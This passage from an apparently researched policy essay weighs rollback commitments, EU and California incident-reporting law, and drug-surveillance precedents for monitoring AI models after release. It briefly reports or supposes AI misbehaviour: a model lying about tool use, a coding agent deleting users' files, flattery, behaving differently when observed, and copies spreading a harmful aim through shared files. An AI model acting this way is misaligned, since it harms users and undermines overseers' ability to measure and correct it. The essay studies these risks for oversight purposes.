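Rehearsing rollbacks also lowers $C$, and it lets the developer measure reversal time instead of guessing it. At each release, the developer could send 1 per cent of users back to the old version for a day, and record how long this took and what broke. The September incident happened a month after OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule, yet the job ran for more than two hours after a person had started checking. The rule may not have covered that job, but if it did, the people involved needed more practice.

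Someone other than the product's managers should decide whether to roll back, because managers whose bonuses depend on the number of users will give $C$ too much weight. The decision-maker also needs the authority to act without the product team's agreement. Publishing the commitment, like publishing the thresholds, makes it harder to abandon. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. The same arrangement could cover crossed thresholds, including cases where the company decided not to roll back.

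A commitment with all of these features might read as follows:

> If reviewers confirm more than 20 harassing replies per 100,000 in any seven-day period, we will return all users to the previous version within 24 hours. Only the board's safety committee can stop the rollback, and it must publish its reasons within a week. We will keep the previous version ready for 90 days and rehearse the rollback every month.

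OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less specific. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers if OpenAI published them and stated what it would do when they were met. For incidents, the framework promises only that response teams will investigate and "if necessary, take action". The lack of a firmer commitment matters most for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand, but monitoring can protect people only if someone acts on the results.

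### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one optional way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks before putting it on the market (ALLAI, 2025). They must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise its risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

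They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must then provide updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe any corrective action, including a rollback, but the code's reporting rules don't require developers to roll back. The deadlines also leave time for more harm before the authorities are told. At 300 failures a day, a 15-day deadline allows 4,500 more failures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report.

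The power to force a withdrawal comes from the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that doesn't comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model, and the AI Office can open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company's voluntary promise to roll back could therefore become a legal duty in the EU.

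California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, TensorFeed reports. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

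Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, so a rollback commitment in that framework would have some legal force there. The state cannot use the law to order a model off the market. Each fine is small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to owe these duties, so damage to the company's reputation would probably make up most of $P$. The fines also give companies a reason to avoid specific promises, since these give them more to violate.

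Both laws are mainly about severe harm. The systemic risks in OpenAI's framework, which the company wrote to satisfy both laws, include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that flatters its users twice as often as its predecessor is unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk. For most alignment properties that developers can measure only after release, a rollback will therefore depend on the company's own promise.

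### The case against automatic rollback

A promise to roll back a model whenever a measurement crosses a threshold can cause harm. The more measures a developer tracks, the more false alarms it gets, and if each one triggered a rollback, the developer would keep switching users between versions for no reason. People who disliked a new model could also force a rollback by provoking bad replies until a measurement crossed its threshold.

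The older version may also be worse in some other way. In the data of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lied about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2 but helped less often with violent wrongdoing. On a service with 10 million replies a day, going back to GPT-5.2 would prevent about 14,000 lies about tools each day but add about 900 replies that helped with violent wrongdoing. A rule that tracked only lies about tools would trigger the rollback, which could easily be the wrong choice.

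Returning to an old version of software can also bring back security flaws that engineers have since fixed. An old chatbot may be open to jailbreaks that people discovered after it was replaced, and attackers will know which ones to try.

These are good reasons to make rollback automatic in some situations and not in others. At a 1 per cent stage, it can be automatic because a false alarm affects few people and delays the launch by perhaps a few days. At full traffic, the developer could automatically stop any further expansion, then roll back unless a named person prevents it within a short deadline. In the example, each hour of deliberation allows about 12 more failures, which seems acceptable if the failure is an invented tool result. If the model is deleting customers' data, the developer should immediately cut off its ability to delete anything and investigate the cause afterwards.

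The security objection is weaker if the developer keeps its safeguards separate from the model's weights. It can then run the old weights behind the newest filters, provided it has tested that combination in advance. The developer should also compare the two versions on every measure it tracks before promising to return to the old one. If the old one is clearly worse at something important, the developer should commit to a different fallback, such as the new model without its tools or a smaller model with fewer abilities.

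A human veto still leaves room for the self-interest that the commitment was meant to restrain. Requiring whoever uses the veto to publish their reasons only partly solves this, but a veto with that requirement is probably better than an automatic rule that engineers disable after a few false alarms.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't roll the model back, so $v$ in the formula has no upper limit. It can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but users decide whether to switch. Suppose the flawed model handles 10 million conversations a day across everyone who runs it, and half of the remaining use moves to the corrected version every 90 days. The flawed model's remaining use then equals about 130 days at the original level. At 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, that is about 39,000 more failures. The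 slowest to switch may include people who prefer the old version because of its flaw.

The developer also loses most of its ability to measure. Conversations take place on other people's computers, so the developer has no traffic to grade, no control group, and no count of users. A recall under Article 93 could force the developer to take down the file, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

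If a developer wants evidence from real use before it publishes weights, it can first offer the same model as a hosted service and complete the rollout stages there, including any long enough to show slow effects. If it finds a fault during those stages, it can roll the model back. But this evidence covers only the model as the developer ran it. Once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards or train the model further, and a low failure rate in the hosted version is weak evidence of how those altered copies will behave.

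## What drug surveillance teaches

A company that starts selling a drug is in much the same position as an AI developer releasing a model. It has test results, but the number of users is about to jump, and some harms will appear only among the new users. Drug regulators have dealt with this situation for decades, and researchers have counted how often late harms appeared and how often companies delivered the studies they had promised.

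### Why trials miss some harms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases each approval on a few pivotal trials. Most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3,000 cases among the first million users. A harm that takes two years to develop won't show up in a six-month trial of any size. Companies also often leave pregnant women and people with several illnesses out of trials, though many of them will take the drug later.

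Regulators could demand larger and longer trials, but patients would go without the drug in the meantime, and some would die waiting. If anything, the FDA has moved the other way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval has been one.

In a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how much this leaves to be discovered. They followed the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted a safety event whenever a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, or the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or issued a public safety communication. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third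 of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that there were 123 events and that 32 per cent of the drugs had at least one. Fricker adds that the median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Late discoveries usually led to a better warning on a drug that people kept taking, so an AI developer that plans only for rollback has prepared for the rarer case. However, the study counts only regulators' actions, so a drug with an unnoticed danger would count as safe.

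Postmarket safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to worry about AI models approved just before a scheduled launch.

### RotaShield

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It went on sale in the United States in autumn 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The label mentioned intussusception, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

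By July 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 in 100,000 infants went to hospital with the condition each year, so the number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 15.$$

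Twelve reports are therefore no more than one would expect from a harmless vaccine if doctors reported every case, but they don't, so the true number was probably much higher. Thirteen of the 15 cases had also followed the first of the three doses, and early figures from a Californian health plan suggested a raised risk too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

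Trudy Murphy and colleagues later compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who hadn't. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the original trials should have produced one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

Merck tested RotaShield's successor, RotaTeq, on about 68,000 infants, half of whom got a placebo. A risk like RotaShield's would have added roughly four to seven cases to the vaccinated half. In the six weeks after a dose, six cases occurred with the vaccine and five with the placebo. Merck learned from the post-release discovery what to look for and how large a trial it needed, much as OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in staff use.

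The withdrawal also had a downside. It was defensible in a country where few children died of rotavirus, but it ended RotaShield's prospects in poor countries too. Rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 children a year, mostly in those countries, where a vaccine with a 1 in 10,000 risk would have saved far more lives than it took. RotaTeq did not arrive until 2006.

### Vioxx

Officials acted within a year on 15 reports about RotaShield, but a much clearer warning about the arthritis painkiller Vioxx led to very little action for years.

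Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR, with 8,076 patients, confirmed that it was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx damaging it. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't settle the question.

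The label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when a trial that did have a placebo group found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Peter Jüni and colleagues then pooled the earlier trials and concluded that the data showed about 2.3 times the normal risk of a heart attack by the end of 2000. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

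Merck's explanation was not absurd. A company with a popular product can nearly always find an interpretation of the data under which the product is fine, and no rule required Merck to act once heart attacks reached a particular number. A developer whose new model does worse than the old one in a canary release could likewise argue that the old one was unusually good. A fixed limit on the harm itself rules out that argument. If a developer suspects that all chatbots encourage dependence, it will need a comparison group of people who use neither the old model nor the new one, because comparing the two models won't reveal a harm they share.

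The public outcry over Vioxx led to calls for better detection of drug risks, as *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* recounts. Congress responded with a 2007 law that let the FDA order safety studies after a drug's approval and required it to build a national system that uses health records to find drug risks.

### Reports without a denominator

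The RotaShield reports were spontaneous, meaning that somebody chose to send them. Such reports are inexpensive to collect and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. But they lack a denominator, the number of patients who received the product, so twelve reports might come from 12,000 patients or 12 million. Nobody knows what share of cases people report, either.

Regulators partly get round this by comparing reports with other reports. Here is an invented example:

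| | Reports of bowel obstruction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 12 | 388 |
| All other vaccines | 60 | 19,940 |

The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report about the new vaccine concerns bowel obstruction, divided by the same odds for the other vaccines:

$$\frac{12/388}{60/19{,}940} \approx 10.3.$$

The 95 per cent range runs from about 5.5 to 19, so chance is a poor explanation. But the ratio doesn't measure risk, because it would be about 10 whether the vaccine caused one obstruction in a thousand infants or one in a million. It also depends on unrelated reports. If a television programme about rashes prompted 1,200 more rash reports for the new vaccine, the ratio would fall to 2.5 with no change in bowel obstructions.

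Publicity can mislead in the other direction too. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Health records then showed that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, and most no longer reported it.

An AI developer rarely needs this ratio for problems a grader can see in a conversation, because it can count the total number of conversations in its logs. Outsiders, like drug regulators, don't have that total. When users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, nobody outside OpenAI could say how many tasks the model had performed. A public incident database would at least have let outsiders check whether file deletion made up a larger share of complaints about Sol than of complaints about other coding agents.

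### Health records and restricted distribution

The records used to clear dabigatran came from the pilot of Sentinel, the system the FDA began in 2008 to meet the new law. In active surveillance like this, the regulator looks for cases instead of waiting for reports. The FDA sends the same query to several insurers and health systems, which run it on their own patient records and send back only totals.

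Sentinel can detect very small risks. Katherine Yih and colleagues used its pilot to study more than a million doses of RotaTeq, a vaccine that had shown no sign of causing intussusception in Merck's trial of 68,000 infants. They found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, we would expect about half an extra case among the roughly 34,000 infants vaccinated in the trial. But someone has to write the query, so Sentinel works best for harms that are already suspected and that send people to hospital, where doctors record them with a diagnosis code.

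AI companies could copy the arrangement fairly directly. An auditor would send them all the same grader and add up the counts. Incidents too few to alarm any one company would still show up in the total.

For drugs with a known serious danger, the FDA can also restrict distribution, under programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy a patient's white blood cells. From 1990, American pharmacies could dispense it only to patients having regular blood tests. Because nobody could get the drug without registering, the companies knew how many patients took it and how many developed the disorder. Of about 99,500 people in the first five years, 382 developed it and 12 died, far fewer than earlier experience had suggested.

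OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted cyber defenders restricts access in a similar way, and it could serve as a similar register if OpenAI required its members to report what went wrong. The FDA ended the clozapine programme in 2025 because it decided that the programme was no longer necessary and made the drug harder to get. Restricted access of this sort needs periodic review to check whether it is still worth the trouble.

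### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval is the closest thing in medicine to releasing a model now and measuring it later. The FDA created it in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company may sell such a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For instance, a shrinking tumour may predict longer life. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if it isn't. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals that the agency's drug centre had granted this way by June 2025.

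For an AI model, the surrogate would be something like a forecast from deployment simulation, and the confirmatory trial would be the measurement after release. The success of this approach then depends on how good the surrogate is and whether the company finishes the trial.

The drug Exondys 51 shows how both can go wrong. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which the body makes almost no dystrophin, a muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought a benefit was likely only if a drug raised dystrophin to at least 10 per cent of the normal level. In the trials it stayed below 1 per cent. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. Its maker, Sarepta, did not produce the promised confirmation on time and still sells the drug (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two similar drugs.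 After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients who took them and patients on placebo was not statistically significant. Sarepta said it would seek full approval.

Most accelerated approvals turn out better than that. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers the 344 that the FDA granted through 2024. Trials had confirmed the benefit in 189, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 45, and 110 were pending. About one in five of the settled cases ended in withdrawal.

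### How often the trials were late

How often follow-up trials run late depends heavily on which trials one counts. In a study that RAPS describes, 54 per cent of 177 follow-up trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 had missed their due date. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, covers only approvals whose trials were unfinished. Of those 104 approvals, 35 had a trial past its original date, and four were late by between five and nearly twelve years.

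The FDA's own figure is the lowest. According to its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 19 of 113 open studies for accelerated approvals (17 per cent) were behind schedule on 30 September 2024. But the 113 include 32 that weren't yet due to start, and they leave out every trial that finished late. The 54 per cent figure is a better guide to whether a company will meet a promised deadline, although it predates the reform described below.

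Other studies that the FDA requires after approval have a worse record than those for accelerated approvals. A quarter of the open safety studies under the 2007 law were behind schedule. Of all the studies the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 per cent six years later, and 24 per cent were running late. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found many still behind or overdue this September.

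Companies have legitimate reasons for delay, such as too few patients with a rare disease. They also have a financial motive to delay, since they lose little from a late trial while the drug is selling, and a failed trial may end the sales. The inspector general estimated that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials were overdue.

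The FDA argues that the delays do end. Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reports that, of products that have had accelerated approval for at least ten years, only 6 per cent are still on sale without confirmed benefit. Some of those are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test on patients without an outbreak. That defence is fair for drugs, which may stay on sale for decades, but it would not be reassuring for a chatbot, which may be replaced long before ten years have passed.

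### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress made four changes to accelerated approval. The FDA may now refuse an accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is underway. It can set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies have to report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug, including when the company has failed to pursue its trial diligently.

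The requirement to start early matters most. Patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug, so a trial that starts after approval may never fill up. Under the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a draft in May 2026, a trial counts as underway if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress makes that date believable, and the first patients have enrolled. Where the FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may require the trial to be fully enrolled beforehand. The agency had already enforced the general requirement in March 2024, when it turned down Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab over enrolment in the confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*.

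An AI developer could adopt this rule almost unchanged. By release day, it should have set up the control group, frozen the graders, and collected the first round of survey answers, because it can't find out afterwards what users believed before they started. Setting up a control group is easier for developers than for drug companies, since they can keep some users on the old model without recruiting anyone.

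Some signs suggest that the reform is working. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue confirmatory studies in January 2026, late by a median of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months, compared with twelve years in 2022. Withdrawal also looks faster. After proposing withdrawal, the FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, but only seven to remove the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new procedure. But Pepaxto is only one case, and its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

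Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdraw a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If the analysis groups drugs by approval date, some of that fall is probably an artifact, because the slowest withdrawals from the later period haven't happened yet and are missing from the average.

After the reform, the FDA could still make exceptions. Elevidys, a gene therapy that Sarepta also makes, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it full approval anyway. Several patients then died of liver failure, and the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys. Parents of sick children protested, and the agency allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o was broadly similar but quicker.

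Confirmatory trials mainly test whether a drug works, so safety needs its own attention. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later had a new warning or some other safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Twelve of the 13 drugs whose required study included a safety analysis had a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 whose study didn't. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that looking for harm helps find it, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about.

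### Where models differ from drugs

AI developers have much better records of use than drug regulators do. A log contains every word of a conversation, the time and the model version, whereas a regulator may have only a billing code. But health records can show what happened to the person afterwards, which logs do not. Sentinel can find an infant who went to hospital a week after a dose. A chatbot's log stops when the user closes the app, so the developer may never learn that he left his wife on its advice.

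Developers can also reverse the release of a hosted model within days, whereas seven months was fast for a drug. They ought to be readier to act on weak evidence, because mistakenly withdrawing a vaccine can leave people without it for years, while mistakenly rolling back a model leaves users with last month's version for a few days. RotaShield was suspended after twelve reports, no more than chance would produce, so requiring stronger evidence before pausing a chatbot would be hard to justify.

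The analogy between drugs and AI models is weakest in how often the product changes. A drug stays the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, so evidence about it accumulates. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, less than a third of the 4.2 years that a typical late drug harm took to surface in Downing's study.

Developers that replace their models frequently can also avoid finishing the measurements they promised. In fiscal 2024, the FDA closed 237 required drug studies, releasing companies from 62 of them because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had been withdrawn. A developer that replaces its model every ten weeks could claim such a release every time. It should probably have to finish the measurement on the successor model unless it can show that the two models differ in the relevant behaviour.

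Most AI models have no regulator equivalent to the FDA, though the US government's approval of GPT-5.6 was an exception. The developer usually designs the study, runs it, grades the results and decides whether to publish them. Drug companies missed more than half of their deadlines even though a regulator controlled their approvals, so it seems unwise to expect better from AI companies that have made commitments only to themselves.

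Harms from models are also harder to define than harms from drugs. Doctors can agree on whether an infant has a blocked bowel, but whether a reply is flattering depends on the grader, so a new grader can change the measured rate. Both fields need comparison groups, because some of the harms they track are already common among the people being studied. Heart attacks are common in people with arthritis, so no single one could be blamed on Vioxx. Breakups are likewise common among people who ask a chatbot about their relationships.

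Finally, a model may well behave differently when it is being observed. Drug surveillance has no method for dealing with this because it has never needed one. Patients may take their pills more faithfully during a trial, but the drug acts on the heart in the same way whether or not anyone is observing.

### Proposals to monitor AI like drugs

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, argue that governments should require monitoring of AI after release, and cite the FDA's tracking of drugs as a precedent. They want regulators to know which businesses build on a model, how people use it, and what harm results. They also want companies to make a senior employee accountable for risks after release and to give vetted outside researchers access. They note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standard corrective actions. The EU and California have since introduced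 incident-reporting duties that cover part of what they propose, though mainly for severe harm.

The most serious objection, which Stein and Dunlop raise themselves, is that a government that scans people's conversations with chatbots limits political freedom. Drug surveillance involves nothing so intrusive. One option they mention is to monitor only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect private chats, but it would miss most flattery and emotional dependence, which occur mainly in those chats. Queries like Sentinel's, which return only totals, look like a better compromise.

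In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered the larger step of licensing frontier models before release. They saw several ways in which the drug approval model fits AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to design trials for them, and many companies contribute to a system before anyone uses it. These objections are stronger against licensing than against surveillance, because surveillance can begin with whatever harms people report.

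In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), who are mostly clinicians and health researchers, expect the known weaknesses of drug surveillance to carry over to medical language models. Nobody can track "off-label" use of a model that will answer any question. Clinicians will under-report problems, as they do with drugs, and a thorough programme would be expensive. They also warn about a US approval route that requires a company to show only that its medical device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. After many such steps, a device may differ greatly from the last one that anybody examined rigorously. A developer that compares each new model only with its predecessor runs the same risk.

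Their example of an untraceable error is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. If it invents a symptom and the doctor doesn't correct it, the next doctor may copy the symptom into later notes, and soon nobody can tell where it came from. Vaccine records offer a partial remedy. American clinics have to record the manufacturer and lot number of the vaccines they give to children, so investigators can trace a bad batch. Hospitals could similarly mark which passages of a record a model wrote, and which version of the model it was.

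## Using post-release evidence in a safety case

A developer that writes a safety case has to argue that the model is safe enough before people use it. If some of the evidence comes only from use, the developer would have to release the model to get evidence it needs to justify the release. A drug regulator can grant accelerated approval and accept proof of benefit later, but the developer seems to have no such option.

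Engineers of self-driving cars have had the same problem for years. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) call it a cyclic dependency. They imagine a company that collects data from 100 million miles of driving, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and then drives 10 million test miles without an incident. Many kinds of events that happen once in 100 million miles would be missing from the data, and together they could make serious accidents common. As far as the company knew, its car would be safe, and it couldn't find out more without selling cars.

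### Breaking the circle one stage at a time

The usual reply is that, before the first stage, the developer has to argue only that any harm in that stage will be limited and that it would notice the harm and reverse the release. It doesn't yet have to show that the model is safe for everybody. It then uses what it learns in the first stage to support the argument for the second, and so on.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights by then, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Nobody could predict the safety of 62 million flights from 1,000. But when an aircraft type first enters service, certifiers need confidence only in the next six months or so, with a small fleet. If those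 months go well, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

Koopman and Wagner accept a version of this reply, with conditions. Before even a small pilot, the company must separately decide, based on evidence, that the car will probably be safe enough. It must respond to near misses without waiting for crashes, and it must not use the prospect of later fixes to justify lower standards before launch. So the reply reduces what the pre-release evidence has to show, but the first stage still depends on that evidence alone.

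Koopman also criticised simpler versions in a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*. He argued that companies put the public at undue risk if they justify more testing by the lack of accidents so far, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He suggested building on the safety case instead. That seems right, because a first stage without problems supports a second only if several other assumptions hold, and the developer has to argue for those too.

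### Four premises behind each step

First, results from one stage have to carry over to the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for only as much as about 120 in summer, and additional winter driving helped less and less.

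Evidence from vetted partners carries over less well to a public release, because the public is probably the harder setting. Far more of it carries over if the early group is a random sample of the public. The model also has to stay the same between stages. A developer that changes the system prompt is releasing a different product from the one it tested, and it needs a separate argument that the change did no harm.

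The monitoring also has to be good enough to have caught a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that note a failure without its type. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is, and the second is usually much worse. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A chatbot developer would have the same problem if it used the label "flattery" both for overpraising a poem and for approving a plan to stop taking insulin. If the developer deletes conversations to protect privacy and keeps only the labels, they should at least record severity.

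Some failures may be invisible to the grader. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has a serious fault, and a 10 per cent chance that the grader can't recognise it. It then runs a stage long enough for a working grader to find the fault, and sees nothing. The chance that the fault exists falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 2.4\%.$$

That is a big improvement, but a longer stage won't reduce it any further. The developer has to test the grader.

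The third premise is that harm during the stage stays within a limit. The developer can estimate the number of failures before a reversal from the failure rate, the traffic and the reversal time, but it also needs a limit on how bad each failure can be. Permissions can set that limit, for example by letting an agent delete files only where a backup exists. Restricting the stage to a small share of traffic does not contain harm that spreads. One user can post a jailbreak that works on other models, and one copy of a model might pass a harmful aim to others through shared files.

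Finally, the developer has to carry out the rollback when it is needed. A rehearsal is good evidence that the developer is able to do this, but it is harder to show that it would. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a day when customers protested its removal, so a company with that history should explain why it would keep a safety rollback in place if customers protested.

If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and they are independent, it should be only 81 per cent sure that all four are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that small doubts accumulate in this way until a large argument seems to deserve almost no confidence, and adds that the claims are often correlated. Here the correlation could well make things worse, because a model whose misbehaviour the grader misses will also do more harm before anyone notices, and managers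 will have no reason to roll it back.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first issued in April 2020, requires safety performance indicators, which provide the field feedback that Koopman and Wagner want. Each indicator is a measure with a threshold, and engineers tie it to one claim in the safety case. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that a claim can also be false when its measure hasn't crossed the threshold.

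Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add that an indicator needs an exposure, meaning the amount of operation over which events are counted. One of their indicators allows at most one aircraft to run off the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. Without the number of operations, engineers could not tell whether a single accident was within the limit.

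A figure that a company tracks becomes a safety performance indicator only when the company writes down which safety claim it would refute and at what value. Until then, even a chatbot's flattery rate is an ordinary performance figure, like its thumbs-up rating. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it is also an ordinary performance figure if no safety claim depends on it.

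The monitoring thresholds discussed earlier trigger an action, such as a rollback. A safety performance indicator should do that too, and it also identifies which part of the safety argument was wrong. Suppose flattery rises above its limit and the developer returns users to the old model. That ends the immediate problem, but the developer had argued that its test conversations resembled real ones, and it now has reason to doubt this for every other property it tested on them. It has to repair the argument before it attempts another release.

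UL 4600 doesn't let companies rely only on lagging indicators, such as crash counts, which measure harm after it has happened. Leading indicators give warning beforehand. For example, a car might have two computers, either of which can drive it alone, and a safety case that assumes each fails about once a year. If one of them is failing every ten minutes, the assumption is false even if the car drives all day without trouble, and sooner or later both computers will fail together. A chatbot's filter could hide a problem in the same way. If it blocks a hundred times as many dangerous replies as the developer expected, users notice nothing, but the claim that the model rarely writes such replies is false.

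Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work on automated driving at Volkswagen companies, set out the argument that engineers implicitly make when they rely on these indicators. Its main claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it:

- The engineers have defined enough indicators. The lagging ones cover every incident and near miss, the leading ones give enough warning to act, and every important part of the safety case has some.
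- They collect violations reliably, analyse them quickly and look for the cause of each.
- They respond adequately, by correcting the safety case, restricting how the product operates, or changing the product. For cars, restrictions range from a lower speed to grounding the whole fleet.

They then raise eleven objections to their own argument, such as that the response may come too late, and propose eight "meta-SPIs" to detect when an objection is true. One detects accidents that happen when no lower-level indicator has been violated. Another detects that a team is falling behind when the same violation recurs before the team has finished analysing the last one. A third detects fixes that don't work.

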